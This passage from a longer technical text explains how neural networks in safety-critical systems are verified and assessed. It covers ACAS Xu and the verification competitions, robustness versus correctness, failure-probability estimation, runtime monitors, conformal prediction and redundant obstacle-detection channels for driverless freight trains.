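Most verification tools have been tested on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the system's very large table of scores for possible manoeuvres. Each has 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for the possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

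Katz and colleagues, who built the Reluplex solver in 2017, wrote ten properties for these networks. One of them requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. With the first solvers, each check took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

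Verification has progressed a lot since then. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) gave the tools just under two minutes for each check. Three tools solved all 186 checks, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

Each of those 47 counterexamples is an encounter in which a network breaks its requirement. A verdict on whether the network meets that requirement does not give its error rate, because the encounter might come up on every tenth flight or never, and neither the proof nor the counterexample shows which.

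### What the tools can solve now

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, set 3,373 problems in the main track, on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Time limits averaged a little over two minutes. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its makers wrote in two months, mostly with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple baseline, which searches for a counterexample and then tries once to find a proof without splitting the problem, solved 46%.

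The 94% depends heavily on which problems people submit. The previous year's results for the same winning tool show how uneven its performance was:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
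| CIFAR-100 classifier | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to analyse, since the largest network was among the easy ones and one of the smallest was the hardest. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel vary, so the region to check was very small. The transformer uses operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Its proposers had also removed the problems that a simple method could solve, so the tool would solve a larger share than 125 of 200 on randomly chosen images.

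The regions can also be physically tiny. One benchmark tests whether an indoor robot's classifier gives the same answer when, for instance, the camera moves by up to a hundredth of a millimetre either way. The taxiing aircraft from the braking example moves 1.6 metres between two images, which is 80,000 times the width of that region.

A verifier is itself a program and can be wrong. In a 2025 verification competition, one set of 50 problems had a hidden counterexample in each, so any claimed proof was false. One tool claimed to have proofs for 12 of the problems and another for 18. Usually nobody knows the right verdict in advance, so a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers' long-term aim is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Rounding can also cause errors, because many solvers reason about exact numbers while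 the installed network computes with rounded ones. Some of the competition's counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another.

These statements all concern the network alone. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a companion competition in which tools must verify the whole loop, where the network steers a moving system and its outputs affect the inputs it receives next.

### Why robustness is not correctness

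People most often verify image networks for local robustness. A network is robust at an image x with label y if it answers y for every image made by changing each pixel of x by at most some amount ε. This property rules out some failures like the one Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce, in which turning one pixel of a dashboard photograph green changes a network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one.

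In many tools and papers, the property to be proved omits the label and requires only that the answer stay the same as at x. Proving this does not show that the answer is right. A device that never brakes is robust at every input, for every ε, but misses every hazard. Suppose the braking network misses a No Entry sign against a low sun in one image, and a solver proves that it gives the same answer for every image within two brightness levels of that one. The proof is valid, but it shows that the network misses the sign in all of those images.

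Using the true label at the centre solves only part of this problem, because the proof assumes that all the surrounding images have the same correct answer as the centre. That assumption is usually safe when the images differ only in brightness. But if the region is large enough to contain both an image with a faint sign and one without, a network that passes the check must be wrong on one of them.

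Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers, all trained to make such proofs easier. One of them sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. On 10,000 test images, with changes of up to 2 levels out of 255, the results work out as follows:

| Result | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Right, and proved right for every permitted change | 66.0% |
| Right, but some permitted change makes it wrong | 10.9% |
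| Right, but the solver reached its limit of 1,000 seconds | 6.6% |
| Wrong on the unchanged image | 16.5% |

The last row is the ordinary error rate, and no robustness proof can lower it. Training for more robustness may raise it. The corresponding network trained for changes of up to 8 levels is wrong on 42.8% of unchanged images. The harmful changes in the second row come from a search for the worst case, not from a camera, so that row isn't an error rate for real use.

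### When a complete specification exists

To prove that a network is correct over a region of inputs, a solver needs the required output for every input in that region. Engineers who could specify all those outputs would usually have no need for a network. Networks that replace a table, as in ACAS Xu, are an exception, because the table provides the required outputs in principle but is too large or too slow for the aircraft. The ten published properties for ACAS Xu cover only part of what its table contains.

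Other cases with few inputs come close. One competition benchmark covers controllers whose state has two to six dimensions, and the solver has to determine whether a safety condition holds in every state within set limits. In 2025 the winning tool settled all 12 problems, proving the condition in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. A partial specification can also be useful. Engineers may be unable to state the right prediction for a network that predicts when an aircraft part will wear out, but they can require the prediction to move in the right direction as a sensor reading gets worse.

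Nobody can write a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the image shows a person. One workaround is to put an image generator in front of the network and verify the two together. In a competition benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and produces a camera image with a vehicle at that distance. The combined system therefore has only five inputs, and the correct output is known because the network has to recover the distance. In 2025, three tools solved all 21 problems in the benchmark, proving 9 and finding counterexamples for 12. The analysis of the taxiing controller in the table uses the same method.

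Such proofs hold only for images that the generator can produce. If it never produces images with snow on the lens, the proof does not cover that condition. Whether the generated images resemble real ones is an open question, as it is for any simulator.

Where a complete specification does exist, verification can produce a failure probability instead of a pass or fail result. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe quantitative verification, which computes the share of inputs in a region that satisfy the property. In the two-neuron example, the machine should stop for x from 0.2 to 1, but it does not stop for x from 0.2 to 0.25, so it fails on 6.25% of the range. People may not appear at every distance equally often, so to get the probability of failure on demand, engineers have to weight each part of the range by the operational profile, which describes how often each distance occurs in use.

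### From cells to a failure probability

Dong and colleagues build their reliability assessment on this weighting. They divide the input space into small cells. For each cell they estimate the probability that an input in real use falls there, and the share of inputs in the cell that the network gets wrong. The failure probability is then

P(failure) = Σ P(cell) · share wrong in the cell, summed over all cells.

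Here is the calculation for the two-neuron network, using three cells and an invented profile of where people are when the machine should stop. It assumes that all positions within a cell are equally likely.

| Closeness x | Probability | What the network does | Share wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.001 | never stops | 1 | 0.0010 |
| 0.24 to 0.28 | 0.002 | stops above 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
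| 0.28 to 1 | 0.997 | always stops | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.0015 |

The probability of failure on demand is 0.0015, which is within the SIL 2 band. Two-thirds of this probability comes from the first cell, where the network is perfectly robust, but its output is always wrong.

This works only if the assessor knows the right answer throughout each cell. Dong and colleagues therefore base the cell size on the distance between inputs with different labels. If any two inputs that need different answers are more than a certain distance apart, all the inputs in a small enough cell need the same answer, so one labelled example gives the right answer for the whole cell. They call the resulting measure astuteness, because it counts an answer only if it is both stable and correct.

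They also explain why they measure the share of inputs that go wrong in each cell instead of using a solver for a yes-or-no check. A cell fails that check whether one input in a billion goes wrong or all of them do. In the table, counting both failed cells as entirely wrong would give 0.003, twice the true value. For a large image network, where nearly every cell may contain some harmful input, the same rule would push the estimate towards 1. Every application tolerates some risk, so an assessor needs to know that the share is small enough, which is often easier to show than a share of zero.

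Assessment is kept separate from the search for faults because a good attack program finds as many wrong answers as it can, and the number it finds depends on how extensively it searches.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on synthetic and benchmark datasets and in case studies with a simulated underwater vehicle, a physical ground vehicle and a healthcare application. Their framework starts from the hazards of the whole vehicle, uses a fault tree to derive a limit for the classifier, and compares the cell-based estimate or its confidence bound with that limit. The method has therefore been tried beyond toy data, but only in demonstrations. Confirming a predicted failure rate of, say, 1 in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of independent tests, which the prediction was meant to make unnecessary.

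### What goes wrong with many inputs

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If engineers divide each input into ten ranges, the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network give 100,000 cells, and a computer can check them all. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs and gives 10³⁰⁷² cells, so a test set of a million images covers practically none of them.

Engineers can instead sample cells and estimate the total from the sample, but this brings back the statistical error that the analysis was meant to remove. They also still have to find each cell's probability, and a million images is very little data for estimating a distribution over 3,072 inputs.

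Cells centred on test images do little to bound the error rate, even though the proofs for them are correct, because the probability that a real image falls into one is close to zero. Suppose the camera photographs a motionless scene twice, and random noise typically changes each of the 3,072 values by one brightness level. About 38 of the values (1.2%) will then differ by more than two levels. This puts the second photograph outside the region where a solver proved the network robust to changes of up to two levels, although the two pictures look identical to a person.

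Larger cells would catch more real images. They would also be harder to verify, and more likely to contain images that need different answers.

The most promising solution is to describe each image by a few numbers, such as the inputs to an image generator, and to divide that smaller space into cells. With five numbers, 100,000 cells are enough again. The estimate then depends on how well the generator reproduces what the camera will see, including rare conditions for which it had little training data, so an assessor who accepts the failure rate must also accept the generator.

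### Combining proof with sampling

Analysis does not have to cover the whole input space to be useful. In the three-cell example a solver can settle the first and third cells completely, leaving only the middle one, which has a probability of 0.002. Suppose engineers draw 100 random inputs from that cell and the network gets 25 wrong. The 95% upper bound on the share wrong is then about 33%, and the failure probability is at most

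0.001 + 0.002 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0017.

Getting a bound that tight by sampling from all demands would take more than 100,000 samples, because hardly any of them would be demands on which the network can fail.

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, turn this idea into a general algorithm for conventional programs, called DiSE. It takes a program, the probability distribution of its inputs and a condition on the output, and it returns an interval for the probability that the condition holds. The algorithm starts with the whole input space as a single region and runs the program on a few random inputs. At each step it then chooses between two actions:

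- run the program on more inputs from one region, which narrows the statistical uncertainty there;
- split a region along a branch that the program takes, and have a solver try to prove that the condition always holds, or never holds, in one of the parts.

The algorithm picks the action with the larger expected reduction in uncertainty per unit of computation. The half-width of the interval is the statistical uncertainty in the sampled regions plus the total probability of the regions that have been neither sampled nor analysed by the solver. Regions that the solver has resolved add nothing to it. The algorithm stops when the half-width is small enough.

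In the paper's illustration, a monitoring program can fail only for inputs of 50 or more, which have a probability of 0.0057. One call to the solver rules out failure for smaller inputs, which make up the other 99.43% of the distribution. Every later sample comes from the inputs of 50 or more and is equivalent to about 176 samples from the full distribution.

Ray and Thakkar prove that the interval contains the true rate with the stated confidence no matter when the algorithm stops. DiSE uses bounds that hold for all numbers of tests at once, whereas an ordinary confidence bound holds only for a number fixed in advance. This makes DiSE's intervals somewhat wider. The guarantee assumes that the input distribution is known exactly.

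A solver could save the most runs when the target failure probability is very low. Showing a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ by sampling alone takes 3 billion runs without a failure. If a solver has settled everything except a region with probability w, only 3w / 10⁻⁹ runs are needed, which is 3,000 for w = 10⁻⁶. These figures are calculated, and Ray and Thakkar did not carry out such a demonstration.

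Ray and Thakkar took 601 programs from a public verification benchmark and excluded 475, mostly because the programs used unsupported features or ran too long. Results on the remaining 126 were mixed. DiSE found the exact rate for 59, against 51 for a version that only split and proved, and the median half-width of its intervals was 0.003, against 0.043. A version that only sampled never found an exact rate, but its median half-width was 0.0005, and it gave a narrower interval than DiSE on 62 of the 126 programs. The benchmark doesn't include real input distributions, so Ray and Thakkar assumed one in which small numbers are the most common.

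The combination is more efficient than plain sampling when failures are rare. In a test on a program that classifies server load, the task was to decide whether the probability of an event, which was 0.67%, was above or below a given limit. DiSE needed about 520 runs however close the limit was. When the limit was within 0.05 percentage points of the true value, 200,000 runs of plain sampling were not enough to decide. For events more common than about 1%, plain sampling took less computation.

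### Whether this extends to neural networks

Ray and Thakkar did not test DiSE on neural networks. It handles programs that calculate with whole numbers, and they excluded programs that used floating-point arithmetic, as most networks do. DiSE also assumes that inputs vary independently of each other, but neighbouring pixels in an image do not.

These limits come from the tool more than from the theorem. The proof requires correct region probabilities or a known bound on their error, a solver that is never wrong when it settles a region, and sampling bounds that hold at any stopping time. A sound network verifier could replace the solver. The theory does not rule out applying the method to a network with a few sensor inputs and a written requirement, such as ACAS Xu or the two-neuron example.

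When a network's inputs are camera images, it is difficult to prove its answers correct for a large enough share of the situations it will meet. A new image has almost no chance of falling within the regions around real images that solvers can handle, and no formula defines which images contain a hazard. If a solver could prove that the network answers correctly in 90% of hazard situations, weighted by how often they occur, the number of failure-free tests needed for the SIL 4 limit would drop from about 30,000 to about 3,000. If the solver can prove nothing, the method is still valid but amounts to ordinary sampling with slightly wider intervals.

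### Using the network's own partition

Peleska and colleagues (2023) estimate a trained classifier's residual error from the way the classifier itself partitions its inputs, rather than from a grid of cells that does not depend on how the network works.

The two-neuron network shows how a network can partition its inputs internally. For x below 0, neither neuron is active, between 0 and 0.5 only the first is, and above 0.5 both are. Within each piece, the network reduces to one simple formula. A real network has vastly more pieces, but test images will tend to gather in some of them, so the number to consider is more manageable than 10³⁰⁷² cells. Engineers can check which pieces their tests have reached and how often the network was wrong in each.

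Wiesbrock objects that the estimate assumes complete and representative data. The same problem affects Wiesbrock's method for constructing operational profiles. Suppose a classifier has 100 rare groups, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In a random sample of 10,000 images, each group has a 37% chance of not appearing, so about 37 of them will go untested. Together they account for 0.37% of real use, and if the network is wrong in all of them, its error rate is too high for SIL 3. Statistical methods can account for groups missed by chance, provided the sample is random. If the images all come from daytime runs, groups that would appear at night are also missing, and counting what is in the dataset will not reveal their absence.

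A group also reflects which inputs the network treats alike, and the safety requirement may call for different decisions on those inputs. In the small example, the piece from 0 to 0.5 contains the missed hazards between 0.2 and 0.25 and correct decisions on both sides of them. A detector that can't tell a person in dark clothing from a shadow may well put both in the same group, and if the test images for that group show only shadows, the group's measured error rate will be zero.

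## Monitors, fallbacks and redundant channels

Even when engineers combine tests and solvers, the error rate they can demonstrate for a camera network may stay far above the limit for the safety function. Designers can still try to meet the limit by adding components that stop some of the network's errors from causing harm.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) equates a network's error rate under the operational profile with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. Even when every input is a demand, the network's error rate differs from the whole safety function's probability of failure on demand if a runtime monitor checks the network during operation and can trigger a fallback, or if a second channel makes the same decision by other means.

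### What monitors check

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they look for. They built one of each kind for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

- Operating conditions: the monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the ranges in the operational design domain. For example, it rejects an image if the aircraft is banked by more than 10 degrees. The readings would come from sensors other than the camera, and the rules are simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods.
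- Unfamiliar inputs: the monitor measures the brightness, saturation, irregularity and number of edges in each image. If any of the four is more extreme than nearly all the values in the training images, it rejects the image. The usual name for this is out-of-distribution detection.
- Signs of failure inside the network: the monitor stores the ranges of values that the network's last layer produced when its detections were right, and rejects a detection whose values fall outside them. Other monitors of this kind look at the network's confidence, or at whether successive outputs are consistent.

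The network can process an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on one that resembles its training data, so the second kind of monitor detects errors only indirectly. The third kind looks for errors more directly, but the version described here examines only the network's detections. It therefore needs a separate rule for images in which the network detects nothing. In a function that stops for obstacles, those images include the ones in which the network missed a hazard.

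### What a monitor does to the failure probability

Suppose a rejection makes the machine stop, and stopping is safe. A dangerous failure then requires the network to miss the hazard and the monitor to accept the miss:

P(undetected failure) = e · (1 − d),

where e is the probability that the network misses a hazard and d is the share of those misses that the monitor catches. With e = 1% and d = 99%, the result is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The monitor would lift the function from the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 to the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

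An assessor needs evidence for both numbers. For e, this means an upper bound, which is equivalent to a lower bound on the network's reliability. *Quantifying Lower Reliability Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* (Scheerer, Take and Klamroth, 2024) addresses such bounds. For d, the evidence has to come from the misses that this network makes in real use, because a monitor may do much worse on those than on the errors its supplier used for testing. For example, a monitor might catch 99% of the misses when its supplier tests it on blurred and darkened images, but only half of the misses on normal-looking images, where most misses in use occur.

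| Kind of miss | Share of demands | Monitor catches | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| On visibly degraded images | 0.2% | 99% | 0.002% |
| On normal-looking images | 0.8% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Total | 1% | 59.8% | 0.402% |

The function now fails on about 40 demands in 10,000 instead of 1, although the network is the same and the supplier's 99% is a correct measurement.

Measuring d takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches more than 99% of misses, engineers need to test it on 299 independent misses, and it must catch them all. A network that misses 1% of hazards has to process about 29,900 hazard situations to produce 299 misses. Testing the complete function directly against a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 situations. So the monitor can lower the failure probability a hundredfold without reducing the number of tests needed to prove it. Engineers can generate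 misses much faster by corrupting images, but then they are measuring the case in the first row of the table.

### The cost in false alarms

A monitor also rejects some correct decisions. If a network gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, a monitor that catches 99% of the wrong decisions and rejects 5% of the right ones will reject 99 wrong decisions and 495 right ones.

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
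|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 99 | 1 |
| Network right | 495 | 9,405 |

Five out of six rejections are unnecessary. If the machine makes one decision a second, it will stop unnecessarily about once every 20 seconds. Even at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would stop nearly 30 times in an eight-hour shift, and its operators would be tempted to bypass the protection. Requiring several rejections in a row reduces the number of stops, but it delays the response to a real failure.

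### When no safe fallback state exists

A press or a freight train can usually stop. An aircraft in the air can't, a ventilator that switches itself off may kill the patient, and a car that halts in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. In such cases the fallback has to keep the equipment working, for instance with a simpler controller, another sensor or a person who has time to take over. This fallback can fail too, which adds a term to the formula:

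P(failure) = e · (1 − d) + r · q,

where r is the share of demands on which the monitor hands over control and q is the probability that the fallback then fails.

If the table's 10,000 decisions are all demands, the monitor hands over to the fallback 594 times. A fallback that fails once in 100 attempts adds about 6 failures to the single undetected one, making about 7 in 10,000. About five of these happen when the network was right, so false alarms reduce safety as well as convenience when there is no safe state. The fallback's failure probability, q, is hard to estimate if the fallback is a person who has had nothing to do for hours.

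The fallback may also perform worst in the conditions that trigger it. If a monitor rejects images taken in fog, the fallback has to operate in fog, so engineers should measure q in fog rather than across all weather.

### How many errors monitors have caught in tests

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed its outline too inaccurately or marked something else as a runway. The network was wrong on 20.2% of images by this strict standard. The first two columns of results below are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

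| Monitor | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal signals | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Only the monitor of internal signals was clearly better than chance at picking out errors. The network was wrong on 38% of the images this monitor rejected, compared with 20.2% of all images. This comparison is a slightly unfair test of the monitor of operating conditions, which is supposed to reject any image from outside the permitted approach, even if the network handles it well. Dario and colleagues conclude that the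 loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

They then corrupted the images with noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The monitor of internal signals caught only 6% of these errors, probably because the noise disturbed the signals it relies on. The monitor of unfamiliar inputs caught all of them, but only by rejecting every image. In heavy fog it rejected 95% of images, although the network was right on 71%. But under a medium blur that imitates frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images and this monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors.

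Engineers can also train a monitor to detect a specific kind of error. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch trained one to recognise when a detector has missed people. It compares a vector derived from the detector's internal signals with a vector for the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. They trained the monitor on photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone, so that the two vectors point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone and diverge when it has not.

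The monitor was set to reject 5% of the photographs in which the detector found everyone, then tested on 2,693 others. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. In the photographs that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5%. With three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar images as the monitor, that figure was only 65.1% to 65.5%, hardly better than with no monitor. This is plausible, since the test photographs came from the same collection as the training data and few were unfamiliar.

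The gain was smaller on other kinds of image. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people detected rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six sets that also included cartoons, sketches and paintings, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. (The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new kinds of image as well, which its own results contradict.) Most machines will never have to process cartoons, but the smaller gain suggests that a trained monitor, like the network it checks, does worse on unfamiliar kinds of image. This monitor also needs a second large network running alongside the detector, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured the delay.

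Much higher detection figures usually refer to a different kind of error. *ESupNNet* (2026) describes a small additional network that examines the relations between a classifier's output scores. It detects errors that arise when a hardware fault flips bits in the stored parameters and makes a sound network behave abnormally. Its detection accuracy is above 90%, and it adds at most 1% to the computation. An intact network that mistakes a person for a shadow does not have this damage, so the 90% figure is not evidence for the value of d in the formula above.

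### Confidence scores and calibration

The simplest monitor uses a number that the network already produces. Most classifiers give each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and the fallback can take over whenever the highest score is below a threshold. But networks often give high scores to wrong answers.

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers:

P(answer is right | score = s) = s, for every s.

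A network's confidence score should match how often it is right, so 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Engineers check this by grouping test results by score and counting the correct answers in each group. If the scores are too high, engineers can often correct them with a formula fitted to separate data.

A confidence score can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for particular kinds of input. Suppose that, of the answers with a score of 0.9, three quarters come from daytime images and the rest from night images. If 97% of the daytime answers and 69% of the night answers are right, the average is 0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 69% = 90%, so the score is calibrated. But the error rate at night is 31%, about three times the 10% that the score implies. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) gives an example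 of a prediction that is perfectly calibrated overall but uncalibrated for particular inputs. Its proposed certification tests therefore repeat the calibration check within subgroups.

Calibrated scores can also be useless for detecting errors. A network that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold will separate its errors from its correct answers. Very high scores are also hard to verify: by the zero-failure bound, supporting a score of 0.9999 takes about 30,000 independent answers with that score and no errors.

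### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Dario and colleagues class it among the monitors that reject uncertain outputs, and cite applications to railway signals and runway detection. It works with any trained network:

1. Collect n labelled examples that played no part in training.
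2. For each one, compute how badly the correct answer fits the network's output, for instance as 1 minus the score of the correct answer.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate α. Sort the n values from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it t.
4. For a new input, put every answer whose value is at most t into the set.

Then

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α,

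provided that the n examples and the new input are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. The proof takes one line. If the order doesn't matter, the new input's value is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the chance that it ranks above position (n + 1)(1 − α) is at most α.

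In a safety function, the machine can stop whenever the prediction set contains "person", even if it also contains "clear". The calibration examples should all be hazard situations. Otherwise the guarantee covers all decisions together and, like overall accuracy, can hold even if the machine misses nearly every person.

Suppose engineers collect 999 images with a person in them and set α to 1%. The procedure then uses the tenth-lowest "person" score as the threshold for stopping. A new image of a person has a 1% probability of scoring below it. The guarantee holds even for a very poor network, but the threshold may then be so low that the machine stops for almost everything.

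The 1% is an average over both situations and the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. If 5% of encounters happen in fog, the machine may miss 0.5% of people in clear weather and 10.5% in fog. With 999 examples, about one calibration set in 20 gives a threshold whose true miss rate is above 1.6%, and the engineers cannot tell from the procedure whether they have such a set. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 they need at least 9,999 hazard images, and one set in 20 still gives a true rate above 3 in 10,000. Since 9,999 tests without a failure would give the same bound, conformal prediction does not reduce the number of samples needed for rare failures.

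The guarantee means that, averaged over many hazard situations drawn in the same way as the calibration images and over many calibration sets, at most 1% of people go undetected. It does not mean that the machine has a 99% probability of detecting a particular person standing in front of it in fog. If the first snow falls or somebody replaces the camera, new images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images, and the guarantee no longer holds. Successive frames of one encounter are also not exchangeable with images from a thousand separate encounters.

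### Redundant channels

A redundant channel makes its own decision instead of judging the network's, as a monitor does. If either of two channels can stop the machine, the safety function misses a hazard only when both channels miss it. If each channel missed 1% of hazards and their misses were independent, both would miss 1 hazard in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). The drawback is again more false alarms, which nearly double because either channel can cause one.

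Engineers have long known that a shared cause can disable several hardware parts at once. A common model assumes that a share β of each channel's failures affects both channels and that the rest are independent. With a failure probability p per channel,

P(both fail) = β · p + ((1 − β) · p)².

For p = 1% and β = 10%, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 1,000. Because the second term is so small, making each channel ten times better would improve the pair only about tenfold, compared with 100-fold if the channels were independent.

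With networks, dependence can arise without any shared component, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that each channel misses a hazard in situation x. Even if the channels fail independently within every situation,

P(both miss) = average of a(x) · b(x) = (average of a) · (average of b) + covariance of a and b.

The covariance is positive when both channels find the same situations difficult. In the following example, each channel misses 1% of hazards overall.

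| Situation | Share of demands | Each channel misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 2% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 1% | 0.5% |

Both channels miss the same hazard in one case out of 200, which is 50 times the rate for independent channels. Each channel fails only on hard demands, so when one fails, the other has an even chance of failing too. Two networks trained on the same images are especially likely to share hard situations, because the same conditions are rare in their training data and the labelling errors are the same. Pairing a camera with a radar is more promising, since fog is hard for the camera but much less so for the radar. If each sensor does well where the other does badly, the covariance between their failure probabilities can even be negative.

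The three monitors for runway images overlapped little. Separately, they caught 23%, 20% and 20% of the network's errors. Together they missed 52%, close to the 49% expected if their detections were independent. The monitors examine different things: flight data, image statistics and the network's internal signals. There is less reason to expect two networks that process the same image to make different errors.

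Engineers can measure how often two networks miss the same hazards by running both on the same labelled cases. If each misses 100 of 10,000 hazards and their errors are independent, both should miss the same hazard about once. Fifty joint misses would rule out independence. Finding none would be much weaker evidence for independence, because that result is still consistent with a joint rate of 3 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs therefore applies to networks too.

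### The driverless freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies redundancy to obstacle detection on freight trains that run on ordinary open track with nobody on board. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska set the limit for this hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper end of SIL 3, on the grounds that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. The analysis covers speeds up to 120 kilometres an hour, because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

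The basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing without AI. Alternatively, both channels can use neural networks that were trained differently. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and if both do, it passes on the shorter distance. The full system has three such modules and a second voter, which brakes the train unless all three modules report a clear track, so an obstacle goes unreported only if all six channels miss it.

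The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Published results suggested that no channel of either type could yet get below 2%. It also assumes that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade the images, twice in 24 hours. Sensor and voter faults turn out to have little influence, so the failure probability of a module is close to the product of its channels' miss rates, 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. The rest is multiplication:

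| System | Missed per demand | Hazards per hour | Relative to the limit of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 times |
| Two modules | 0.0016² | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | twice |
| Three modules | 0.0016³ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1/300 |

The first hazard rate comes from a revised version of the analysis, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023). The original paper gave 6 × 10⁻⁵. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that three modules with cameras alone could achieve an acceptable hazard rate.

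Peleska and colleagues assumed the 4% rather than measuring it on a working system. They note that no public database of railway obstacles existed at the time, and they had tried their own method for estimating a network's residual error only on a standard set of handwritten digits. But the result depends much less on the 4% than on the assumption that all six channels fail independently. Even at a miss rate of 10% per channel, three independent modules would still meet the limit.

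The design can tolerate very little dependence between channels. With one demand every 12 hours, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows the system to miss 1.2 obstacles in a million. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, the system exceeds this limit once more than about one in 33,000 of a channel's misses is common to all six. If 8% of obstacles are hard to see, and each channel independently misses half of those and no others, the miss rate per channel is still 4%. But all six channels then miss 0.08 × 0.5⁶, or 1.25 obstacles in 1,000. This gives a hazard rate of about 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is a thousand times the limit and roughly what the calculation gave for a single module.

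Gleirscher and colleagues address dependence between the channels. Separate hardware deals with shared equipment faults. They expect at least one channel to recognise fog, snow or a sandstorm from its own images and to stop the train. For the remaining errors, they propose finding the pixels on which each channel based its answer and testing whether the two sets are statistically independent. If they are not, developers have to retrain or redesign the network. They report no results from this test.

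The test may also measure the wrong thing. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their sets of pixels should be strongly related. Two channels that use different parts of the image can also still both miss a grey object on grey ballast at dusk. Counting joint misses on the same images would be more direct, but a rate of 1.2 in a million is far too low to confirm that way, because it would take about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss.

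The unanimous vote also makes false alarms more frequent, because any one of six channels can stop the train. If each did so wrongly once in 100 hours, the train could make an unnecessary emergency stop about every 17 hours. Peleska and colleagues suggest that with better channels, the system could act when two out of three modules agree, which would reduce such stops. They also point out that EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling electronics, accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults. Under that standard alone, the multiplication in the table cannot be used to claim protection against a trained network's errors.

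## Evidence from systems in use

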